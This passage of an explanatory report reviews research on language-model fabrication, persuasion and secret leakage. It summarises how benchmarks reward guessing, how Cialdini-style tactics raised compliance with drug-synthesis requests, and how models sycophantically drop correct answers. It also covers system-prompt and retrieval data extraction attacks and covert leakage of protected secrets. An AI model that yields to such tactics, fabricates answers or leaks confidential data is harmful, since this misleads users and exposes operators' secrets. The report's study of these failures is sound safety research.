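Kalai and colleagues examined how ten benchmarks score abstention, all of them featured on four influential leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams; SWE-bench, which tests software repairs; and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a made-up answer could still score higher than "I don't know".

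The survey shows that the best-known tests reward guessing, but not that they cause models to guess. Developers don't usually train a model directly on its leaderboard score. Kalai and colleagues argue that the scores still influence which data, designs and training methods developers choose. This is plausible, but they didn't train matched models under different scoring rules to see whether one fabricated more. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes without separating the two in an experiment. They also didn't test the rival explanation, based on measurements inside the network, that models fabricate out of over-compliance.

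The toaster question also fits the scoring argument imperfectly. The shop had no policy on international gifts, so any policy the assistant stated would be wrong, and a guess would score no better than abstaining even on an accuracy test. A model could still learn to guess if developers select it using questions that nearly all have answers, because that selection would do little to make it treat unanswerable questions differently.

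### Telling the model the price of an error

Exams have long penalised wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes to how AI researchers use such penalties. The first is to add them to the main benchmarks instead of creating additional specialised hallucination tests, which seldom appear on leaderboards. The second is to state the scoring rule in each question, which the *Nature* version calls an "open rubric". A model could then guess freely when told that there is no penalty for errors and be more careful when told that it would lose 3 points for each one. Without a stated rule, whether a cautious model or a bold one scored higher could depend on which penalty the examiner chose.

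The *Nature* experiment tested whether such scoring would encourage developers to adopt a safeguard against fabrication. The researchers put SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They then had each model answer twice, compare the answers and abstain if they disagreed. This safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

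When the questions stated a rule equivalent to a one-point penalty, the safeguard improved every model's score. GPT-5's, for example, rose from 0.18 to 0.30. The safeguard also helped slightly when the questions stated that errors carried no penalty, but for that condition the researchers had changed it to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. A one-point penalty favoured the safeguard even when the questions didn't mention the penalty, but the open rubric also let a cautious model do well on plain accuracy.

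The models still judged poorly when to answer, even after being told the rule. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how confident they want an assistant to be. The shop's customers wouldn't say either, so the shop would have to choose a threshold for them.

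### What retrieval changes

A retrieval-based assistant can answer from a document it has just read. If a shop's manual contains the refund rule, it hardly matters how often the rule appeared in the training text. Retrieval therefore removes much of the problem with rare facts, as long as the search finds the right page and the model reads it correctly.

Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search fails to produce a confident answer, a test without penalties for wrong answers still rewards guessing. They also note that search may not help with errors such as miscounted letters, where the question already contains everything the model needs.

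Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, applied penalty scoring to three commercial retrieval products, including one from CustomGPT.ai, the company they work for. They deducted 4 points for an error, so answering raised the expected score only above 80% confidence. For questions that the documents could not answer, they deducted 4 points for any answer, even a true one, because the model must have taken it from its training instead of the documents. This rule suits a shop whose assistant must state the shop's own policy, not one common elsewhere. The most accurate product answered nearly all of these unanswerable questions and lost first place under penalty scoring, though its gap to the winner narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

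Because do Rosario and colleagues did not tell the products about the penalty, they measured how each one behaves as sold. They trace the differences mainly to each product's policy on whether to answer when the search finds little useful information. An operator may be able to change such a policy without retraining the model, but cannot change the singleton rate of the training text.

### Is the cause the scoring or the network?

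Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the scoring explanation. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, has to continue the text and has no mechanism for withholding an answer. They say its probabilities reflect which words tend to occur together, not knowledge. In their view, better scoring could therefore change how a model phrases its answers but could not remove the cause of fabrication. They conclude that only an outside check can do that, and cite their own "Licensing Oracle", a program that compares claims with a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if a claim fails.

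But "I don't know" is also a continuation of the text, and Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that models can learn to produce it as a pattern. The disagreement is over whether a model can produce it on the right questions. The *Nature* experiment suggests that current models can do this to some extent. They abstained more as the stated threshold rose, and stating the one-point penalty raised all four models' scores under that penalty even without the safeguard. Abstaining at random would have moved those scores towards zero, so the models were probably withholding answers that were more likely to be wrong than right. The Licensing Oracle's success shows that an outside check can work where a suitable store of facts exists, but it doesn't rule out other methods.

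Poor confidence estimates are a more practical obstacle. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that models from several families consistently gave high confidence scores to wrong answers. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on questions it gets right only 60% of the time. Under the rule with t at 0.75, it would answer them all and lose an average of 0.6 points on each. If developers used this scoring rule in training, the losses would push the model to abstain more often or estimate its chances better. A shop that only copied the rule into its system prompt would get no such correction, and its assistant could keep confidently inventing gift policies.

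## Experiments on persuading models

The shop's assistant invented a gift policy without any pressure from the customer, but the customer with the kettle did press it for a refund. Researchers have run large experiments to find out how often such pressure works. They measure whether a user can get a model to do something it should refuse, such as explain how to make a controlled drug, and whether a user can get it to give up a true answer for a false one. The kettle exchange had some of both, because the assistant stated the refund rule correctly and then promised a refund anyway.

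Giving in to a harmful request and changing a factual answer need separate treatment because the user's objection can deserve more weight in the second case. A stranger who wants a drug recipe can rarely give a reason that would make the request acceptable, but a user who disputes a factual answer may be right.

### Getting a model to do what it should refuse

The psychologist Robert Cialdini sorts the ways people win agreement into seven principles: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity. Commitment means that people who have agreed to something small tend to agree to something larger. Social proof means that people tend to follow what others do, and unity means that they tend to agree with those who share an identity with them, such as family. Cialdini worked with Meincke and colleagues on the 2026 study in which persuasion raised compliance with drug-synthesis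 requests from 35.3% to 51.3%.

That study tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which all reason before they answer. For each principle, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of the three models, six substances, seven principles and two types of prompt, or 126,000 in all. Another language model then scored each reply as a refusal, partial compliance (some of the chemistry, but without details such as quantities) or full compliance.

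Each of the seven principles raised compliance in every model tested. Of these 21 increases, one for each pairing of a model with a principle, 19 were statistically significant. The effect for a particular model and substance can be much larger than the average. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that an appeal to unity raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance on one substance from 6% to 66%.

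The researchers had run a simpler version a year earlier. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model that does not reason before answering, either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. Across 28,000 conversations, the tactics raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. The table compares the 2025 and 2026 results for the drug request.

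| Principle | 2026, control | 2026, with tactic | 2025 drug request, control | 2025 drug request, with tactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 0.7% | 100% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 29.6% | 54.2% |

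Incidental wording evidently affected these models at least as much as the persuasion tactics did. The control prompts left out the tactics, yet GPT-4o mini explained how to make the same drug in 0.7% of conversations with one control prompt and 99.9% with another. In 2026, the control rates ranged from 19% to 57% for the same models and substances, a spread more than twice the average effect of persuasion.

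This limits how far the main result generalises but doesn't invalidate it, since the researchers compared each tactic only with its own control. The 126,000 conversations used seven pairs of prompts, adapted to six substances, and running more conversations with the same prompts cannot show how a different pair would perform. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the figures as a ranking of the principles.

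Commitment had the largest effect, from 47% to 83%, but its control was the least closely matched. The model had already answered a milder request in the conversations that used the tactic, but not in the control conversations. That earlier answer may have worked as a commitment does in people, but it may also have given the model an example to copy or made the whole subject look acceptable.

### How far the compliance results reach

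The tactics' average effect on compliance fell from 39 percentage points in 2025 to 16 in 2026. Meincke and colleagues say this is unsurprising, because the first study used a smaller model without reasoning and included an easier request, the insult. However, the insult explains little of the drop, since the tactics raised compliance in 2025 by 38 points for the drug and 39 for the insult. When the researchers added more insults and drugs to that study, the effect shrank to 28 points, so it does depend on which insults and drugs are requested. The models, substances, prompts and scoring all changed between the two studies, so the drop is only weak evidence that models have improved.

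Better evidence comes from the preparation of the later study. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that compliance "plummets" when a newer model detects a persuasion tactic, so they had to make their tactics subtler. The 16 points therefore measure the effect of tactics that the researchers had refined to escape notice. A clumsier attempt might have lowered compliance. Attackers can also refine their tactics, so the average doesn't measure how likely either a typical user or a determined attacker is to succeed.

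The choice of substances also affects the numbers. The researchers used a pilot to pick six substances on which the models neither always refused nor always complied. This is a sensible way to detect an effect, because persuasion cannot lower a refusal rate that is already zero and may not work on a request that models always refuse. But it means that 35.3% is not the rate at which these models help with drug synthesis in general. The same problem arose in a small follow-up to the 2025 study with GPT-4o, a larger model. The tactics raised compliance in only half of the conversations, and in the rest the model was already complying or refusing nearly all the time.

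All three models in the 2026 study were among their makers' smaller, cheaper ones, and all the prompts were in English. It is not known whether the strongest models would yield as often.

The automated judge is a smaller worry than it may seem. Suppose it marks a share a of refusals as compliance, and misses a share b of the replies that really complied. Then:

measured increase = true increase × (1 − a − b)

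If both shares were 10%, a true increase of 20 points would show up as 16, so random mistakes would make persuasion look weaker than it is. Mistakes would be a problem only if they depended on the tactic, for example if the judge tended to rate friendly replies as helpful. Two human raters agreed well with the judge (a correlation of about 0.73), but according to Dolan, people checked 70 conversations, about three for each pairing of model and principle.

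The scale counts a reply as full compliance if it gives a substantial procedure with specifics such as quantities, temperatures or yields. A model could meet that standard by making the specifics up. Some of the replies that these studies count as giving in to persuasion may therefore also be fabricated, and someone would have to check the chemistry to find out how many. Any such overlap matters for the question of whether the three failures are related.

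Even with these limits, the experiments show that weak reasons can get a model to break a rule its developer set. None of the seven tactics made the requests safer to grant. The effect also depends on who seems to be behind the request. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a claim about a survey of people made a model more likely to comply, while the same claim about a survey of AIs had no effect. In *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Burton (2026) reports that AI agents with lower status were more likely to follow harmful requests in simulated conversations.

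### Giving up a true answer

GPT-4o mini gives us a reason to doubt that yielding on a request and yielding on a fact are the same weakness. In the 2025 study, persuasion got it to break its rules in most conversations, but in an experiment on facts it was the hardest of six models to persuade.

That experiment builds on work by Xu and colleagues, whose paper *The Earth is Flat because...* (2024) found that models could be persuaded over several rounds to assert plainly false claims. Xu's team used four kinds of appeal: repeating the claim, arguing for it, citing credible sources and appealing to emotion. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Fan Huang, Haewoon Kwak and Jisun An of Indiana University used the same design as a baseline and added six strategies. Two made the message appear to come from a member of the model's own group or from a supervisor. Another two changed the message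 itself, by making it politer or adding statistics. The last two changed the model receiving it, using a system prompt that described the model as having a trait such as low self-esteem.

The researchers selected 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and hate speech detection, keeping only those on which GPT-4o had given its answer a probability of at least 95%. A model answered each question and then received up to four messages, written by GPT-4o, arguing for the wrong answer. After each message, the researchers asked the question again and read the answer from the next-token probabilities. They did this in a separate prompt so that it could not influence later turns. This check can detect a changed answer even when the model's reply rejects the argument.

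Robustness varied widely between models. With the four basic appeals, GPT-4o mini's average robustness score was 71.7%, meaning that in 28.3% of cases it started with the right answer and gave it up within four messages. Llama 3.2-3B, a very small model from Meta, scored 3.5%. The first message alone produced 82.5% of its changes, so the later messages made little difference. Otherwise, a model's size didn't predict its robustness well. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored 49.3% with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and 32.5% with 72 billion.

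Five of the six models were easiest to persuade on medical questions. GPT-4o mini scored 84.0% on general facts but 42.9% on medical questions, where the average across all six models was only 18.0%.

The strategies had no consistent effect. A note attributing the message to an authority made Mistral 7B, a small French model, harder to persuade, raising its score on general facts from 8.9% to 27.4%. Politeness also made Llama 3.2-3B harder to persuade. The system prompt about low self-esteem lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 19 points on average. Combining the best strategies lowered GPT-4o mini's score further, to 49.4% on general facts, but left Mistral 7B much more robust than its single worst strategy had. The control prompts in the Wharton studies showed that models respond to a good deal of wording that has nothing to do with persuasion. The mixed results here fit that finding better than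 they fit the idea that models have inherited a simple list of human weaknesses.

The self-esteem result matters in practice because the shop, not the customer, writes the system prompt. A shop that instructs its assistant to be humble and unsure of itself might be making it easier for customers to talk the assistant into a refund.

Huang and colleagues measured carefully, but none of the models they tested was among the strongest of its time. Other tests suggest that some models resist simple repetition much better. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a study in which users kept repeating a false statement to seven models. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of the responses affirmed it. Some models accepted the statement in one reply and rejected it in the next, which a test with a single question would miss.

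### Asking for confidence, and training against persuasion

People who state an attitude repeatedly tend to hold it more firmly. Huang and colleagues tested whether models do the same by asking them to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 5. This made the models easier to persuade in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. GPT-4o mini lost nearly 19 points on average. The exceptions came mostly from the two weakest models, Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B, which had the most room to improve.

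When a model eventually changed its answer, its stated confidence had usually started at around 4.2 and fallen with each message before the change. An operator could still treat a falling score as a warning, though collecting the score may make it more likely to fall. The researchers suggest measuring confidence separately from the reply.

They then tried two defences. The first was a one-sentence instruction in the system prompt to keep correct answers when faced with persuasive arguments. The second was further training on 400 questions where the model had abandoned its correct answer, with example replies that named the rhetorical tactic and kept that answer. They tested both defences on 100 more questions of the same kind, so the starting scores in this table differ from those above.

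| Model | No defence | Instruction | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

The training helped GPT-4o mini a great deal but did almost nothing for the two Llama models, even though they had trained on their own mistakes. This difference may come partly from the training method, because GPT-4o mini was trained through OpenAI's service, while the researchers trained the others with a method that adjusts only a small part of the network. Much of the gain came from a single sentence of instruction, which beat the training for three of the six models and came within eight points of it for the other three. GPT-4o mini kept 95% of its answers when asked to,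 which suggests that much of its earlier giving in did not come from failing to recognise a bad argument.

The result might also mean that a model told to stand firm resists every argument, including correct ones. Every message in this experiment argued for a wrong answer, so a model that ignored them all would have scored 100%.

### Showing or hiding the earlier answer

When a customer objects to an answer in an ordinary chat, the model reads its own earlier answer along with the objection. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind and University College London found a way to separate the earlier answer from the objection. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google.

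They first asked the model which of two numbers was the latitude of a given city, and read its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options. Then they told it what another language model had supposedly answered and how often that adviser was right. The researchers had invented the adviser, so they could set its answer and accuracy as they liked. It agreed with the model's first answer, disagreed or gave no opinion, and its stated accuracy ranged from 50% (no better than chance) to 100%. The model then gave its final answer.

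The important manipulation was whether the model could see its first answer at the second step. The researchers left the answer in the text for half of the trials and replaced it with a pair of x's for the other half. A person would still remember their answer, but a model has only its context, so the replacement left the model with no trace of its earlier choice, while the researchers kept a record of it.

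Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2% respectively. Seeing the first answer gave the model no new information, since it had just worked it out from the same question, but made it much less likely to switch. Psychologists call this tendency in people a choice-supportive bias.

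The researchers also tested other explanations for the bias. To check whether Gemma was just copying the text in front of it, they asked it to pick the even number out of two and replaced its answer with a wrong one. It corrected the answer 74.5% of the time, so it was not copying blindly. To check whether any visible answer would have had the same effect, they attributed the first answer to a different model. The bias disappeared, and Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden. Gemma favoured the answer only when the text presented it as Gemma's own. This may be part of what happened in the commitment conversations at Wharton, where the models could see that they had already complied.

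To judge whether the model gave the adviser too much weight, Kumaran and colleagues compared it with a reasoner that follows the rules of probability. Say the model starts with confidence c in its answer, and an adviser who is right with probability q picks the other one. The model's confidence should become:

c(1 − q) / [c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q]

With c at 0.8 and q at 0.7, this gives 0.63, so the model should become less confident but keep its answer. On average, with its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved 2.6 times as far as it should have when the adviser disagreed. In this example, its confidence would fall to about 0.37, and it would switch answers. When the adviser agreed, its confidence moved only about 1.1 times as far as it should have.

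The error is clearest with an adviser that is 50% accurate. Its advice is no better than a coin toss, so the formula leaves c unchanged. Yet when such an adviser disagreed and the first answer was hidden, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. Dropping a fairly confident answer on such advice is gullible in the sense this report uses.

But a chat resembles the shown condition, and there the two biases had opposite effects. Even after allowing for the boost in confidence from seeing its own answer, Gemma gave disagreeing advice about twice the weight it deserved. On these questions the boost had a slightly larger effect than the overweighting, so Gemma's final confidence in its answer averaged 0.09 above the correct level, compared with 0.30 below when the answer was hidden. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to answers they could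 see. Gemma gave too much weight to disagreement but not to agreement, which counts against sycophancy as the whole explanation, because a model that merely deferred to others should have overweighted both.

### Models that yield more when they see their own answer

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, by Oisin Suttle and David Lillis, found the opposite pattern in one family of models. Suttle and Lillis had models decide 15 real legal appeals on which the judges had split. In one experiment, a model first ruled on the facts alone. It then received an argument that GPT-5.1 had written for the losing side. The conversation either included the model's earlier ruling or left it out.

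GPT-5.1 and the DeepSeek models behaved much like Gemma and were more likely to keep their earlier decision when they could see it. All four Claude set-ups were more likely to change their decision when they could see it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger of two reasoning budgets, changed its decision in 11% of trials when it couldn't see the earlier one and in 55% when it could. For Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, the figures were 29% and 88%. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely changed its decision in either case.

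Suttle and Lillis attribute the Claude result to sycophancy left over from training for helpfulness. The difference in format between the two experiments makes this plausible. Kumaran's adviser was another model, with a stated accuracy and no stake in the answer. In the legal test, the argument came from the user right after the model's own ruling, so it looked like a complaint. Without the ruling, the same argument was just a brief to read. If this is right, the Claude models yielded more because the user seemed unhappy than because of the argument. Running both formats on the same models with the same questions would settle it, but nobody has done this yet.

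This is the more worrying finding for the kettle case, because the customer's plea came right after the assistant's refusal and the customer was plainly unhappy. An operator could try leaving the assistant's earlier reply out of the context and having it decide contested refunds again from the facts and the rule. The legal results suggest that this would improve the Claude models' decisions but make those of DeepSeek's models worse.

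### Why resistance alone is the wrong measure

Most of these experiments reward a model for not moving. To see what that misses, suppose that an assistant answers a share a of questions correctly and that a user then objects to every answer, wrongly when the answer was right and rightly when it was wrong. If the assistant keeps a share r of its right answers and corrects a share v of its wrong ones, then:

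accuracy after objections = a × r + (1 − a) × v

An assistant that starts out 80% right and never changes its answers keeps all of its right answers (r = 1) and fixes none of its wrong ones (v = 0), so it stays 80% right. One that always gives way falls to 20%. One that keeps 95% of its right answers and fixes 70% of its wrong ones rises to 90%, but a test of resistance alone would rank it below the assistant that never changes its answers.

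The sum r + v exceeds 1 only if an assistant responds to the merits of the objection. An assistant that changed its mind at random, say 30% of the time whatever the user said, would have r = 0.7 and v = 0.3, for a total of 1. An assistant that never changed its mind would also total 1. Huang and colleagues measured something close to r but had no way to measure v. Their robustness score even counts a question in the model's favour if the model answered it wrongly from the start, because it had no right answer to abandon.

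The legal study shows how misleading a resistant model can be. In its main experiment, a model acting as judge read arguments from two competing advocates, also language models, of differing skill. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so the advocate's identity should not have affected who won. They defined persuadability for a pair of advocates as:

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won against the other, and n is the number of cases. The measure runs from 0, when both win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins. Across 20 set-ups of judge models, the average over all pairs ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time on average. The strongest advocate beat the weakest 63% to over 90% of the time.

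GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, was the least persuadable judge, but this seemed to be because it could not tell good arguments from bad. In follow-up tests, its verdict changed in 58% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides. When they gave it only one side's argument, it abandoned its earlier decision about 80% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also scored low on persuadability. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, replaced it in the follow-up tests and looked much more like a judge with its own view of the case, changing its verdict in only 11% of the swapped cases and rarely giving way to a one-sided argument.

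Even a stable view need not be a good one, and a model can be persuaded by the wrong features of an argument. Four Qwen set-ups favoured whichever advocate made more separate points, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one that made fewer. Advocates did slightly better when the researchers showed them the arguments from the real case, so legal substance had some effect. But the models rated GPT-4o poorly as an advocate, and two law graduates who compared the advocates' work did not. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs of arguments, which suggests how hard it is to decide what ought to persuade a judge.

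Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal had already argued in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) for measuring both how well a model resists bad corrections and how well it accepts good ones. They found that training a model to do only one made it worse at the other. They therefore trained models on conversations of both kinds, so that the models learned when to change an answer and when to keep it. These models did best overall on a mixture of helpful and harmful persuasion, and worked better in teams with other models. Suttle and Lillis cite later work by Tan and colleagues (2025) that similarly aims to help models tell arguments that lead towards the truth from misleading ones.

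Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' results cast some doubt on the 98.6% that GPT-4o mini reached after training against persuasion. Their results give some reason to expect that a model trained on only bad arguments would respond poorly when a user points out a real mistake. Huang and colleagues never tested this case. They did check that the trained models still answered most questions correctly before any argument began, with scores from 79% to 99%.

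Tests of refusals should also include both valid and invalid reasons to comply, though valid ones are rarer. A model that refused every chemistry request would have looked perfect in the Wharton experiments, even though it would also refuse a chemistry teacher's legitimate questions.

A fair test is easier to build for the shop than for a court, because the shop can look up in its manual which refunds are due. The shop could write pairs of conversations that differ only in what the customer offers after the first refusal. In one, the customer pleads, flatters or complains about the 47 days. In the other, the shop's till record shows that the assistant had the date wrong and the kettle is 17 days old. The assistant passes a pair only if it refuses the first refund and grants the second.

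## Experiments on keeping secrets

Pairs of conversations like these would show whether the shop's assistant can tell a good reason from a bad one, but not whether it can keep the staff page secret. That is harder to test, because a reply can reveal a secret without stating it.

### What a refusal can give away

Consider a guessing game. One player thinks of a whole number from 1 to 16, and the other asks yes-or-no questions. "Is it more than 8?" leaves eight possibilities, whatever the answer. The next question can leave four, the third two and the fourth one. If a secret has N equally likely values, the guesser needs about this many questions:

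questions = log₂ N

Each answer supplies one *bit* of information, so the number in this game is a four-bit secret.

Now suppose the first player may decline to answer. Declining protects the number only if the player would decline whatever the number is. A player who says "no" when the answer is no, and "I'd rather not say" when it is yes, gives away as much as one who answers every question.

A language model computes the probability of each token from the whole context, so a secret in the context can affect any word of the reply, including the words of a refusal. The reply reveals nothing about the secret only if the model would have been just as likely to write it with a different secret in the context.

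Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tested eight commercial models. Each model's context contained a random number and an instruction never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number. The researchers then gave them unrelated tasks and trained a small model to guess the number from their replies. Without any clues, a guesser has 6.64 bits of uncertainty about a two-digit number. Replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced this to 0.54 bits on average, and replies from Claude Opus 4.6 reduced it to 2.06. For both models, the guesser's top choice was always right. The guesser also recovered 82% of the four-digit numbers given to Opus, while a random guess would be right once in 10,000 tries.

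The leak probably happens because models avoid the number they are protecting. Someone told never to mention 37 might list dozens of numbers and leave out only that one, and a patient listener would notice it was missing. When the context held several numbers, the guesser could recover only the protected one. Stronger instructions sometimes made the leak worse. With Opus, the guesser got 5% of digits right under a terse instruction (chance would be 10%) and 64% under a long, emphatic one.

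These figures are the best case for the guesser, which had to know the length of the secret and study many replies from the same model beforehand. Open-ended writing leaked almost nothing. Two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked nothing measurable about numbers of four or more digits. The shop need not worry that a customer will work out the £15 credit this way. But most studies count a leak only when the secret appears in the text, so they probably undercount leaks.

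### System prompts

The system prompt is the easiest secret to study, since nearly every assistant has one. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 1,200 applications, 200 from each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe. They sent every adversarial query ten times. They counted a leak if the developer confirmed it, or if similar content came back at least seven of those times and two reviewers agreed that it was the prompt. Between 81% and 93.5% of applications leaked their prompts, depending on the platform. Of the leaked prompts, 1.6% contained access secrets, such as the keys that let software use another company's service.

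In total, 1,064 applications leaked their instructions and 136 did not. About 52% of those that leaked included an instruction not to reveal them. Outsiders can't read the prompts of the other 136, so this figure doesn't show how much such an instruction helps. But even if all 136 had one, about 80% of the applications with one still leaked.

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) compared models instead of applications. The researchers put a random 16-character code in the system prompt, ordered the model to protect it, and had an AI agent, steered by a person, try to extract it. The study covered 363 models listed on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Of these, 296 revealed the code at least once, 50 were still pending when the researchers reported their results, and the researchers discarded the other 17.

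The "at least once" standard is easy to meet when an attacker can keep trying, because a model that gives way once in 1,000 attempts counts the same as one that gives way every time. The catalogue also includes many cheap and niche models, such as ones adapted for role-play. The result is therefore compatible with the public challenge in which about 6,000 emailed attempts extracted nothing from one assistant. As Serpa and colleagues note, the security organisation OWASP already tells developers that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret".

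### Stored documents

The shop's staff page is in the manual, so it reaches the model only when the search retrieves it. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, made early measurements of this kind of leak. They built one assistant on 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron and another on 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients. They sent each assistant 250 prompts intended to extract whatever the search had found. GPT-3.5 Turbo copied at least 20 tokens from the store in 116 replies with the emails and 115 with the medical conversations, about 46% in each case. When the prompts asked about particular diseases, the medical figure rose to 183 replies, or 73%.

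Newer models still leak secrets, though less often. In *PrivacyBench* (2025), retrieval-based assistants without privacy instructions disclosed secrets in 15.8% of conversations that probed for them. The rate averaged 6.3% for GPT-5 nano, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 26.6% when users asked directly. The search fetched documents containing secrets 62.8% of the time, which left the model as the only safeguard. *CI-Work*, by Fu, Qin and colleagues, simulated office work in which an agent has to pass on some of what it retrieves and withhold the rest. Violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%.

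Much of this leakage may come from models writing more than they need to. *MedPriv-Bench* (2026) had GPT-5 nano answer medical questions from retrieved text. Limiting answers to 100 words cut its leakage rate from 54.6% to 14.8%, and the answers remained useful. Retrieving three passages instead of one raised leakage only moderately. A shorter answer from the shop's assistant could likewise have left out the £15.

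GPT-5 nano's results are also weak evidence that leaking secrets and yielding to persuasion are different weaknesses. It leaked the least of the models in *PrivacyBench*, but one-sided arguments easily swayed a version with minimal reasoning in Suttle and Lillis's legal study. If one trait caused both failures, a model so easily swayed should have leaked more than the others. The evidence is weak because the tests had little in common, and the *MedPriv-Bench* result shows how much one model's leakage can vary with the task.

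### Personal facts

The same fact may be fine to share with one reader and wrong to share with another, so an office agent can't simply treat a document as secret or public. In Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy as *contextual integrity* (2004), whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. The shop may give a customer's address to a courier for a delivery, but not to another customer. Likewise, staff may read the page about the £15 credit.

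In *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023) built a test from the theory. They wrote 270 short stories in which one person confides in a second, who later has some reason to tell a third. Models had to write what the second person should say, with privacy norms in mind. A story counted as a leak if the model revealed the secret in any of ten attempts. GPT-4 leaked in 22% of the stories and ChatGPT in 93%. When the researchers asked people whether the secret should be shared, a majority favoured sharing it in only nine of the 270 stories. In another task, the models summarised meetings at which people had discussed a secret about a colleague before that colleague joined. The summary was for everyone, including the colleague. GPT-4 included the secret 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%.

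ChatGPT leaked these secrets even though it usually recognized the norm against sharing them. When asked directly whether sharing the secret was acceptable, it wrongly said yes only 4% of the time. The researchers also read its step-by-step reasoning in stories where it leaked the secret, and in about half of them it had acknowledged the importance of privacy before the leak.

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test in which, as in those stories, nobody tries to trick the model. The researchers invented ten people with an average of 147 personal facts each. A model received all the facts about one person and wrote a message on that person's behalf, such as a loan application or a letter to a landlord. Each person had about 46 such tasks. GPT-5 played people with three different attitudes to privacy and labelled which facts each task needed and which the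 message should leave out. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three personas agreed.

| Model | Off-limits facts disclosed at least once | Needed facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
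| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

In one startling disclosure, a message to a landlord about a lease mentioned that the tenant's nursing licence was suspended. In another, a message to an emergency room gave the size of a withheld bonus.

GPT-5's 25.1% is the share of facts that it leaked in at least one message, not the share of messages that contained a leak. The models wrote five messages for every task, and a fact was off limits in roughly 26 tasks on average, so the model had about 130 chances to disclose it. By the formula for repeated attempts, a chance of just over 0.2% each time would be enough to reach 25%. With only one message per task, GPT-5's figure was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. An assistant that leaks almost nothing in a short trial could therefore still disclose a good deal over a year.

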